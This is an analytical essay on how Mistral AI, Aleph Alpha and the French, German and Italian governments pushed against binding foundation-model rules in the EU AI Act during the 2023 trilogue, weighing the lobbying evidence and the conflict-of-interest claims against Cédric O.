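# The campaign by Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments against foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

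## How foundation models came into the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In the autumn of 2023, a dispute over one part of the text nearly prevented its adoption. Two young companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, but not the general models on which many products run. The governments of France, Germany and Italy adopted this position only weeks before the negotiations were due to close.

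### A law built around uses

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) says the proposal aims to deal with the risks of "certain uses" of AI. The draft therefore sorted AI systems by their intended use. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, an official timeline of the law, lists four groups. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices outright. High-risk systems would have to meet strict requirements, such as those on management and testing; limited-risk systems would have to follow some transparency rules; and all other systems would have few duties or none. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, and credit scoring as typical high-risk uses.

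A system's place in this scheme depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use that its provider had in mind and stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023), the legal scholar Claire Boine and the computer scientist David Rolnick trace the idea to EU product-safety law. They give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics used in construction for drainage and reinforcement. A manufacturer follows one technical standard if the fabric is going under a road and another if it is going into a dam. The Commission applied the same logic to software. Intended purpose helped decide whether a system counted as high-risk, and then how far the provider had to test it, how accurate it had to be and how long the provider had to keep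 its logs.

That works for a program that ranks job applicants, but not for a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The standard example is GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind one version of the chatbot ChatGPT. People used it to answer email, draft contracts and run customer-service chatbots. It could also play chess, though badly, and Boine and Rolnick note that OpenAI had not deliberately trained it to. The problem predated the Commission's proposal, since OpenAI had released GPT-3, which also had no intended purpose, ten months earlier, in June 2020.

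Lawmakers had to decide whether responsibility for high-risk uses of a foundation model should fall on its provider or on the downstream deployer, the organisation that puts someone else's model or system to a particular use. Deployers of high-risk systems are often schools, courts or emergency services. To comply, they would need access to the training data and technical details of a model they had not built, and Boine and Rolnick thought they were unlikely to have the resources to adapt it. Providers have the data and the engineers but cannot list all the uses in advance. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, also pointed to harm that could occur before a model was used at all. Developers might violate people's privacy while collecting training data, and rules on applications would not cover this.

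The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate, proposed several approaches to general-purpose AI systems within a year. In November 2021, under Slovenia's presidency, it proposed that placing such a system on the market should not in itself trigger any duties. Anyone who put the system to a high-risk use would legally become its provider. In May 2022, under France's presidency, the Council reversed itself and proposed that providers of general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses should meet most of the high-risk requirements, unless they excluded such uses in their instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected that many providers could have avoided the requirements this way. Eighteen months later, France argued against binding rules for the foundation models underlying these systems.

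The Council settled its final version in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and formally adopted it that December. The text kept some high-risk duties for general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out later how they should apply.

### What Parliament asked of every provider

The European Parliament was the institution that could still react, because it had not yet fixed its position. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to treat any system that could produce complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Conservative members objected that this would cover many harmless activities. *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how Parliament then moved to a separate set of duties for foundation models, which would no longer count as high-risk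 by default.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The new Article 28b, in the text that the European Parliament adopted, applied to anyone who provided a foundation model in the EU. Before releasing it, the provider had to:

- identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
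- use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks on their sources and possible biases;
- design the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
- reduce energy and resource use, and build in the means to measure it;
- write technical documentation and instructions that would let downstream providers meet their own duties;
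- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

The provider also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to comply with the act's transparency rules for AI that interacts with people, build in safeguards against output that broke EU law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

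Article 28b had no threshold of size or power, so a start-up with one small model faced the same obligations as OpenAI. It also covered open-source models, even though Parliament largely exempted other open-source AI components from the act.

The burden of some of these duties was hard to judge because so much depended on the word "appropriate". Boine and Rolnick, who favoured regulating foundation models, argued that nobody could then make one predictable, so a duty to do so would be either empty or impossible to meet. The disclosure duties look much lighter. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) assessed a list of disclosures drawn largely from Parliament's text. They rated the extra cost of nearly every item as "minimal", and of the rest as "some", because developers already collected most of the information.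 They did not count legal fees, which may be the larger expense for a small company. They also said they could not confidently estimate the cost of the more substantive duties, which they would have reserved for high-impact models.

### The trilogue and the Spanish tiers

Parliament's vote opened the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of an EU law. Politicians attend the main sessions, and their staff work through the wording in technical meetings between sessions. The Commission is supposed to mediate impartially. The country that holds the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, speaks for all the member states and needs a mandate from them for what it offers. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023.

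Much of the persuasion happens outside formal meetings, through non-papers, which are unofficial documents that state a government's negotiating position without formally committing it. The United States sent one in August 2023 with suggested edits, including one that would require the experts who checked foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent. France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper of their own in November.

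Euractiv, a Brussels news site, reported that on 17 October the Spanish presidency circulated possible compromises for the trilogue of 24 October. For foundation models it suggested a tiered approach, with basic duties for all and stricter ones for the most powerful. The European AI Forum, an association of AI businesses, describes the tiers well in its critical statement *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), which Aleph Alpha co-signed.

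All providers would have to document the model and its training, evaluate it on benchmarks, and record the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Providers of "very capable" models would also have to let vetted outsiders red-team them. The presidency proposed to identify these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Further duties would apply to general-purpose systems with very many users.

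It is unclear who came up with the tiers. According to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, a Parliament official credited the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the idea as Parliament's suggestion. After 24 October, an agreement along these lines seemed within reach.

Spain followed with a draft on 5 November. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it would require every provider to supply technical documentation on what its model could and could not do, and to show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic (large-scale) risks and undergo audits. Two days later the presidency added a plan for enforcement. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes the plan as giving the Commission exclusive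 power to investigate, demand access to a model and impose sanctions.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Spanish presidency, October to early November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers extra duties | Generating content such as text or images | High capability, with training compute as the proposed measure; for systems, the number of users |
| Risk assessment | Every foundation model | The most powerful models |
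| Registration in the EU database | Every foundation model | The most powerful models |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts take part in assessing risks and evaluating the model | Audits of the most powerful models, and adversarial testing by internal or outside teams |
| Enforcement | National authorities, with a new AI Office to coordinate them | The Commission alone |

The Spanish plan was lighter than Parliament's for most developers but stricter for a few on audits and central enforcement. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. This was a guess, because the negotiators had not agreed who should set the criteria for that tier. The Council wanted the Commission to set them within 18 months of the act's entry into force. Parliament wanted them in the act itself, arguing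 that legislators should make such an important decision.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha in 2023

The two companies that came to represent European AI in this dispute were both far smaller than those American firms. Former Google and Meta employees founded Mistral AI in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. The company had eighteen people that autumn, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In September it had released its first model, Mistral 7B, under an open-source licence, and Article 28b would have covered that kind of release.

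Aleph Alpha was older than Mistral. Jonas Andrulis, who had earlier sold a company to Apple and worked there, co-founded it in Heidelberg in 2019. It built its own language models and sold them largely on the promise of European control. Public administration was an important market, and the state of Baden-Württemberg was already using its technology in an administrative support system. In early November 2023 the company announced $500 million in new funding. TIME reported that the company had raised the money, while Taylor Wessing more cautiously called it a funding commitment.

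Even at face value, these sums were small compared with the billion-dollar partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic. Taylor Wessing judged OpenAI, Meta and Google to be far ahead in computing resources, money, data and talent. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, doubted that the Europeans would catch up and expected European applications to be built on American models. Both companies wanted foundation models left out of the act, and their governments were receptive.

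### The walkout of 10 November

The talks broke down in the second week of November, though accounts differ on the day. Taylor Wessing says they broke down on 9 November in the Council's working party on telecommunications, and repeats a report that Parliament's representatives ended that meeting two hours early. This account seems to confuse two meetings, because a Council working party consists of member-state officials and Parliament has no seat in it.

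The other evidence suggests that Parliament's team walked out on Friday 10 November, during a technical meeting of the trilogue. The Euractiv journalist Luca Bertuzzi gives that date in *EU's AI Act negotiations hit the brakes over foundation models*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), published the following Monday, also reports that the negotiators broke off on the Friday. Interviewed the next week for IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, spoke of the moment "last Friday as we in Parliament left the room". Most likely, then, governments raised their objections in the working party on the Thursday, and Parliament's team left the trilogue meeting a day later.

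Large member states had asked the Spanish presidency to withdraw the tiered approach and now opposed any binding rules for foundation models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, named France and Germany, and Taylor Wessing and Corporate Europe Observatory add Italy. This left Spain without a clear mandate on the subject of the meeting, and according to Table.Media, Parliament's representatives left together for that reason. Zenner said that on the day of the meeting he would have put the act's chances of passing at 10 percent at best. By the following Wednesday he was back to 50 percent, three weeks before the last trilogue of the year on 6 December.

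## What Mistral and Aleph Alpha did to influence the law

Most of the public evidence on the two companies' lobbying comes from three campaign groups: Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels, LobbyControl in Germany and the Observatoire des multinationales in France. Corpwatchers' *Trojan horses* presents their findings as joint research, so the groups' separate articles do not independently confirm one another. Official records in Paris and Berlin support some of their findings and contradict one of their claims.

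### Mistral in Brussels and Paris

Mistral began lobbying within months of its founding. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the company was founded on 28 April 2023, a few days before the usual date of May 2023 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission's digital department, to discuss generative AI (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer and put Cédric O in charge of its EU relations.

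O advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 to 2019 and then served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. He testified to the same inquiry the day after Mensch. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, described him as a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral from April 2023, through his consultancy Nopeunteo, and a public affairs adviser until February 2024. Mensch had named only Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix as his co-founders. A biography of O published by the Prairie Institute uses the phrase "non-executive co-founder", which probably explains the difference.

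O's most visible act was an open letter in June 2023, the month Parliament adopted its position. He started it with René Obermann, chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the venture capital fund La Famiglia. About 150 European companies signed. They warned that the AI Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". The letter therefore represented a much wider group than Mistral, including large industrial firms that would mostly buy or adapt models.

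Mistral also had access to the French president. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and Dust, another French AI start-up, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote on Twitter that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next.

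Mensch and O both sat on the committee on generative AI that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had set up to advise the government. That gave Mistral two seats, which was a lot for a company with about twenty employees. Meta, Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes also had members on the committee.

According to Euractiv's report on the November walkout, O led Mistral's lobbying and argued in public that the act could kill the company. Mensch made a narrower objection in an interview after the December deal. He said the law should not force Mistral to disclose business secrets, because the company would lose know-how and competitiveness.

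### Aleph Alpha in Berlin

Aleph Alpha had no former minister working for it, but it had direct access to serving ones. Corporate Europe Observatory counts 12 meetings between the company and German ministers or state secretaries (the most senior officials below a minister) from June to November 2023. The company met Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economy minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing, among others. In August the government also invited the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, to its retreat at Meseberg, a country house outside Berlin, where he met the whole cabinet.

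LobbyControl obtained the papers Aleph Alpha used in its lobbying. The company insisted in them that the law should regulate only applications of AI models, not the models themselves. The German government later took the same position.

Aleph Alpha declared spending only €30,001 to €40,000 on lobbying in 2023, and using the equivalent of 0.35 of a full-time post, according to its entry in the German federal lobby register (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). The company first registered on 17 August 2023, midway through the period of the 12 meetings. The entry describes its lobbying as individual conversations, events and occasional written statements on particular bills.

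The company supplied the figures, and the register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, so they may leave out work in Brussels. They also exclude lobbying by allies. Aleph Alpha belonged to Bitkom, the main German digital industry association, and to the German association of AI companies, both of which could make its case at their own expense. Even so, the entry is good evidence that a large lobbying operation does not explain the company's access to ministers, who wanted to meet it.

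An internal memo from Habeck's ministry, the BMWK, helps explain why. In April 2023, before the series of meetings began, it recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage. A German company with media appeal gave ministers an obvious way to do that.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Critics said O had gone from writing digital policy to profiting from it, and that he may have broken the conditions the French state had set for his new career.

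France's transparency authority, the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), sets those conditions. For three years after ministers leave office, it checks whether the paid work they plan to do in a company is compatible with their former duties. Under the penal code, a former minister risks three years in prison and a €200,000 fine for working for, advising or investing in a company if, in the previous three years, he or she had in office supervised it, signed or advised on contracts with it, or proposed decisions about it.

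O asked for clearance to set up a consultancy as he left office. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) allowed it on condition that, in his private work, he did not:

- work for, advise or invest in any company covered by that offence, or in one closely tied to it;
- provide services to the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs, or lobby them, until 20 May 2025;
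- lobby ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, or former ministerial advisers still in public posts, until three years after they had stopped working together.

HATVP's first condition covered only companies O had dealt with as a minister, and Mistral did not exist until eleven months after he left office. Corporate Europe Observatory is wrong to say that HATVP had forbidden him to own shares in tech companies. HATVP had reasoned that O could not have taken any official decision about his own consultancy because he had not yet created it, and the same logic applies to Mistral.

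HATVP did use the rule to block O from joining the board of Atos, a large French IT company. Atos had received state subsidies in 2021 for quantum computing, 5G and cloud projects, and O's office had advised on the funding. In *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022), HATVP found a "substantial risk" that he would commit the offence.

The limits on lobbying are more awkward for O because they covered the economy and digital ministries, which helped to form France's position on the AI Act. They did not cover the Commission or the European Parliament, so he was free to lobby in Brussels. Nor did they mention the president, who is not a member of the government under French constitutional law. Critics could show a breach only with evidence that O himself had approached a ministry or person on the list. Corporate Europe Observatory says he played an "outsized role" in shaping the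 French position, but it does not identify such an approach. His seat on Borne's committee gave him regular contact with the government, though the government itself had set up that channel.

It is also disputed whether O should have consulted the authority about Mistral. The 2022 opinion only "suggests" that he seek advice before his consultancy, Nopeunteo, takes on a client or a shareholding in the digital sector, but it requires him to submit any new paid activity in a company to the authority. O therefore ignored a suggestion if Mistral was simply one of Nopeunteo's clients or holdings, but broke an obligation if his role there was a new paid activity.

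He knew the procedure, because in October 2023, during the AI Act negotiations, he had asked for permission to join the board of Artefact, a digital consultancy. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) granted it three days before Parliament's negotiators walked out. The opinion does not mention Mistral, but in it the authority again barred him from lobbying his former colleagues while in that post and reminded him to submit any further paid activity to it.

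The dispute reached the French Senate on 20 December 2023 (Sénat, 2023). The centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O of having weakened France's position on the law while he owned part of a company that stood to gain. She asked how he could sit on a committee advising the state, and said he had not declared Mistral to the transparency authority. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, left O's conduct for the authority to judge. He denied that private interests had dictated France's position and said the government had listened to everyone concerned.

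Morin-Desailly also referred to press reports of O's "spectacular" enrichment. Corporate Europe Observatory says his Mistral shares had "reportedly earned" him €23 million, but it does not say that he had sold any. The figure is more likely to be the value of his stake at the price of a recent funding round than money he had received, though a stake of that value is still a strong financial interest.

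Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported in June 2024 that the authority had confirmed opening a file on him. In February 2026, Latombe questioned the authority's president, Jean Maïa, about his reappointment. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Latombe described a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in a well-known French AI company and lobbied the EU institutions for it. He named nobody, but the description fits O. Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce the conditions it set, and said a new plan of checks was meant to strengthen its ability to do so. He did not say that O had broken any condition.

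### O's testimony of May 2026

O answered some of this criticism under oath on 13 May 2026. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, suggested that his view of the AI Act had changed between his time in government and his time at Mistral. O replied that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota) and offered to send her quotations to prove it. He said that the negotiations had started while he was a minister, but that the provisions he had publicly criticised had entered the text only in September 2023.

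The date is wrong if he meant rules on foundation models in general. Parliament adopted Article 28b, which put duties on every provider of such a model, on 14 June 2023, and O's open letter appeared that month. In May 2022, the month O left office, the French presidency of the Council had already proposed strict duties for many general-purpose systems.

O may have meant something narrower. At the hearing he mainly objected to rules that apply once the computing power used to train a model passes a certain level, whatever the model is for. Training compute entered the negotiations late, in compromise proposals that the Spanish presidency circulated in October. Even if O meant those proposals, his date was a few weeks off, and they cannot explain a letter written in June.

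His claim of consistency is harder to judge. As a minister in 2022, O told a tech conference in New York that "we need more regulation" and that he would accept different AI rules in Europe and the United States if necessary. A year later he organised companies to warn that the European rules would damage competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the two views "completely different".

That goes too far, because O could support strict rules on uses of AI and oppose rules on the underlying models without contradicting himself. His testimony fits this reading. He called the original version of the act "very balanced" and regretted a delay to its high-risk duties, including those protecting children, although his new company sells AI products for education and would have to bear the cost. His emphasis did change. In 2022 he was willing to accept divergence from the United States, but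 by 2023 his main objection was that regulation would harm competitiveness. "Not one iota" is therefore an overstatement, though the 2022 remark does not show that he ever favoured regulating models.

In 2023 O had argued that the act could kill Mistral. Assemblée nationale records that in 2026 he told the inquiry the compute-based rules were no problem for a company that had raised as much money as Mistral, and that the burden fell on small AI firms, which had to spend on lawyers and compliance staff. When Chatelain asked which articles caused the trouble, O could not remember. Mistral's finances had improved a great deal by then, so he could have believed each claim when he made it.

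### The Microsoft deal

In February 2024, between the political agreement on the act and Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. The investment was only a seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first funding round, but the deal damaged the company politically because it had spent months presenting itself as Europe's alternative to the American companies.

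Green members of the European Parliament asked the commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, in breach of the rules on transparency and conflicts of interest. Separately, the Commission said it would look at the two companies' partnership under competition law.

The suspicion rested partly on timing. Soon after the announcement, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had been preparing the deal during the negotiations. In *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, Bertuzzi (2024) later quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the talks had taken "some months of work". Those months, counted back from February, probably include at least the last weeks before the December agreement, when Mistral was lobbying hardest. Smith's phrase is too vague to show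 whether the talks had begun by October, let alone by the open letter in June.

Bertuzzi had also heard from many people involved in the act that Microsoft, Google and other large companies had lobbied less towards the end. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's account of his reporting, Mistral had done the "dirty work" for them. But a company has good reason to lobby less when a popular newcomer is making its case, whether or not the two have an arrangement. The allegation that Mistral was a front requires further evidence, such as an instruction, a payment for lobbying or an agreed division of labour, and neither Bertuzzi nor the campaign groups have produced any.

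The allegation is still understandable, because the Spanish tiers would have put the heaviest duties mainly on large American companies, and a small European rival might have been expected to welcome that. But Mistral's position can also be explained without Microsoft. In his testimony, O objected that the threshold measured the technology and ignored company size, and he expected powerful models to become ever easier to train. A start-up that meant to build such models would then face the same duties as Google.

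Mensch's account of Mistral's purpose contradicts the allegation. He told the inquiry in 2026 that he and his co-founders created Mistral to counter an oligopoly they had seen forming while they worked for the big American companies. He may be sincere, but ministers who were defending Mistral as an independent European competitor still had good reason to want to know that it was negotiating with Microsoft, even if Microsoft had no say in its lobbying.

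### Did the lobbying move Paris and Berlin?

Corporate Europe Observatory says the two start-ups "tipped the scales". It has strong evidence that they had access to policymakers, especially in Germany, but much weaker evidence that this access changed any government's position.

The French and German governments did change their positions. In December 2022 the Council, to which both belong, adopted a text that kept some high-risk duties for general-purpose systems. By November 2023 both governments opposed binding rules for foundation models. Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied between those dates, but the same period included the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT, Parliament's much more demanding text and a large campaign by American companies, whose chief executives toured Europe to meet commissioners and heads of government. Corporate interests accounted for 78 percent of senior Commission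 officials' meetings on AI in 2023. The American companies also wanted lighter rules on models, so the timing does not show how much Mistral and Aleph Alpha contributed to the change.

In France, Polu's remark about the Élysée dinner is the closest thing to a first-hand account. It is suggestive, but he was describing his own advice, not Mistral's, and the quotation does not include what Macron announced. The announcement could just as easily have been funding for computing power or research as a position on the AI Act.

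The French state also had its own interest. Electron Libre's *The BPI's opaque dual investment in Mistral AI* reports that the public investment bank put an undisclosed sum into both of Mistral's first two funding rounds. Barrot's defence in the Senate was largely about industrial power. He argued that France had fallen behind the American technology giants once and had to get ahead of them in AI. His denial of private influence is weak evidence by itself, since he was answering for his own government. But a government that already held this view and had invested public money in Mistral may not have needed much persuading.

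The German evidence is better because it includes documents. In its papers, Aleph Alpha asked for rules on applications and none on models. Its founder had repeated access to the ministers responsible, and the government then adopted the same position. The company could well have supplied the argument, but ministers might have reached that position without it. Habeck's ministry was looking for a bigger role in AI before the meetings began, and the distinction between models and uses was a common argument in the industry.

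Mistral met Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, within weeks of the company's founding, but the Commission did not adopt its position and may even have devised the tiered approach that Mistral later fought. The companies had the most success with the French and German governments, which already wanted national AI champions. Their lobbying probably gave those governments a ready-made argument and the confidence to hold to it late in the negotiations. Proving that it changed their position would require comparing dated internal drafts from both governments with the records of the meetings.

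## The French, German and Italian proposal for self-regulation

On 30 October 2023, Italy's economy minister, Adolfo Urso, hosted his German and French counterparts, Robert Habeck and Bruno Le Maire, in Rome. Industry representatives from the three countries joined them. Six days earlier, trilogue negotiators had come close to agreeing on a tiered approach. The ministers had held one earlier three-way meeting, in Berlin in June, to discuss critical raw materials.

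Most of their joint press release, reproduced in the Italian Embassy in Paris' *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*, concerns industrial policy. The ministers wanted more venture capital, simpler procedures for cross-border projects and a European consortium to develop language technologies and foundation models. On the AI Act, they asked for an "innovation-friendly and risk-based approach" with fewer administrative burdens. They did not ask negotiators to leave foundation models out. Habeck came closest to doing so when he said that, under the act's approach, rules should apply "where specific risks arise in application". Le Maire said the United States had invested €50 billion in AI the year before, compared with €10 billion for China and €5 billion for the EU, according to AFP's report in The Peninsula's *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly'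 approach to AI* (2023).

The actual proposal came almost three weeks later, after Parliament's team had walked out. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that the three governments circulated a joint non-paper on Saturday 18 November. Rinke (2023), writing for Reuters, presented the agreement as likely to speed up the talks, but a Parliament official told Euractiv that it was "a declaration of war" (*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023).

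### How the scheme would work

In their 2023 non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, Italy, France and Germany distinguished models such as GPT-4 from general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT. They accepted regulation of the systems, but they opposed "un-tested norms" for the models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. They also rejected a two-tier approach.

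The codes could follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process, in which seven large economies were agreeing on guidance for AI developers. The governments also referred to Article 69 of the draft act, which encouraged voluntary codes for AI systems outside the high-risk category.

Under the codes, developers would have to publish a model card for each foundation model, explaining how it worked, what it could do and where its limits lay. The governments gave examples from existing industry practice:

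- the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, which roughly indicate its size;
- the intended use and potential limitations;
- the results of studies on bias;
- red-teaming to assess security.

An AI governance body "could" write guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the body should make suspected violations public.

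No sanctions would apply at first. The governments would allow them only after an observation period, whose length they left open, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the codes' transparency requirements and failed to correct reported breaches. Sanctions would also require a prior analysis and impact assessment. Publishing an accurate card about a badly flawed model would not count towards sanctions, because only breaches of transparency did.

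The governments identified the "mandatory element" of their self-regulation as defining the model cards and making them available. Press accounts obscured this requirement. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* calls the codes voluntary, while The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes voluntary rules that would bind companies once they signed up. The non-paper has no sign-up step and states that developers "would have to" define the cards.

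However, developers had to report on their models, with hardly any duty to test them. The model cards had to address only "some level" of transparency and security, and the non-paper mentions bias studies and red-teaming only as examples. A developer that had done neither could arguably have complied by saying so, unless the guidelines required more.

The German MEP Axel Voss rejected the proposal. In a post quoted by Fortune (2023), he argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which Parliament was already asking for. For an ordinary model, the proposed model card resembled the documentation that Spain wanted from every provider. The main dispute was over whether anyone could enforce the duty to provide it, and whether the most powerful models needed outside scrutiny.

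### Why Italy joined

Neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha was Italian. Urso's statements from those weeks show what he hoped to gain from the alliance, but not why Italy objected to rules on foundation models in particular.

Italy was due to hold the G7 presidency in 2024, and Urso promised in Rome to raise the same topics in the group. A few days later, at Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park, he linked the trilateral agreement to his hope for "a new global alliance, as for the climate", on AI rules (ANSA, 2023). Codes based on G7 principles would have given Italy a leading part in developing them.

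Urso also shared his colleagues' economic aims. Decode39's *Italy strengthens AI efforts with France and Germany* sums up the ministers' plan as simpler rules, investment and support for start-ups and small firms. After the December deal, he and Alessio Butti, the undersecretary responsible for innovation, said Italy would keep pressing for "a simple and clear regulatory framework", according to ANSA's *AI agreement significant step forward say Urso, Butti* (2023). But most small firms would buy or adapt models, and the proposal could have left them to do more of the checking themselves. Italy therefore probably acted for diplomatic and broadly deregulatory reasons, with little specific interest in the makers of foundation models.

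### Hammers and defective models

The proposal is based on the premise that risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that only applications should be regulated because Europe wanted to play in the top AI league. His argument concerns competitiveness and does not help to establish where the risks lie.

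Cédric O defended the premise at his hearing before the Assemblée nationale inquiry in May 2026. Crediting the comparison to the French AI engineer Luc Julia, he said that nobody regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting someone with one. He said the same computing power might help the weather service study clouds, a laboratory develop medicines or a website suggest cat videos. Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur, replied that a hammer does not decide where it will strike. She was thinking of online platforms, whose algorithms choose what people see.

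A simpler weakness of the comparison is that EU product-safety law does cover hammers sold to consumers. If the head flies off, the manufacturer may be liable for the defect, regardless of what the buyer was using the hammer for.

In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), the researcher Jascha Bareis warned that a foundation model's security gaps, poor performance and discriminatory biases could spread to many applications. In written evidence to the Bundestag, Muller also warned that single sources of error could have large effects, since the industry was moving towards fewer and more general models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, in effect treated the model as a product in its own right. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) disputes the argument that the law regulates no other product at the level of the model, noting that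 companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, made a better argument than the hammer analogy. It said that a model's provider could not foresee or fully prevent the effects of every application built on it, and that a model's size did not measure its risk. This is a good reason not to hold developers responsible for everything their customers do, but developers should still have to look for the defects they are best placed to find.

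Suppose a hospital and a bank build on the same model. The hospital uses it to sort emergency patients by urgency, and the bank uses it to score loan applicants. The model misreads text by people who write in a second language, so it underrates some patients' symptoms and some applicants' ability to repay.

Under the non-paper, the developer publishes a model card. If its bias studies covered second-language writers, both customers can learn of the problem from the card; otherwise each has to discover it alone. The bank may notice the pattern in its thousands of old loan files, but the hospital has fewer comparable cases and may miss it. Neither can retrain the model without data and technical details that the developer holds, the problem Boine and Rolnick had raised. The bank can add its own checks, switch models or complain, but the flaw is not in itself a breach of the code. The hospital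 may never learn of the flaw unless the bank or the developer tells it.

Under the Spanish tiers, the developer of one of the most powerful models has to assess systemic risks and let vetted outsiders test the model, and the Commission can investigate and impose sanctions. If testing finds the flaw, the developer could fix it once for both customers. The developer of a lower-tier model must still evaluate it and document the results, but doesn't have to let outsiders test it. The flaw could go undetected under either version, because general tests may not resemble a hospital's notes. The hospital and the bank would still have to test their own systems, so regulating the model would add to the rules on uses without replacing them.

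### Who pays for the rules

The governments said they wanted to spare companies unnecessary administrative burdens. The companies similarly argued that duties on models would hurt small developers most.

In May 2026, Arthur Mensch told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that Mistral had a compliance team of five, which he called manageable for a company of its size, then about 1,000 people. He said a new founder facing the same rules would be afraid and want to leave for the United States. Mistral's staff numbers partly support his argument, since five people were 0.5 percent of its staff in 2026 but would have been about a quarter in the autumn of 2023.

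Mensch's figure covers the combined burden of data-protection law, copyright law and the AI Act, so it does not show how much comes from rules on models. He also said that Europe's main regulatory burden was the lack of a unified market, because each country has its own company, employment and tax rules, which the non-paper would not have changed.

DigitalEurope (2023), an industry association that welcomed the governments' move, cited a larger cost. It said a firm of 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to comply with the act when putting a single AI-enabled product on the market. But this is the cost of complying with the rules on products that use AI, which the three governments wanted to keep. If anything, the figure shows why a small firm would want its model supplier to do some of the compliance work.

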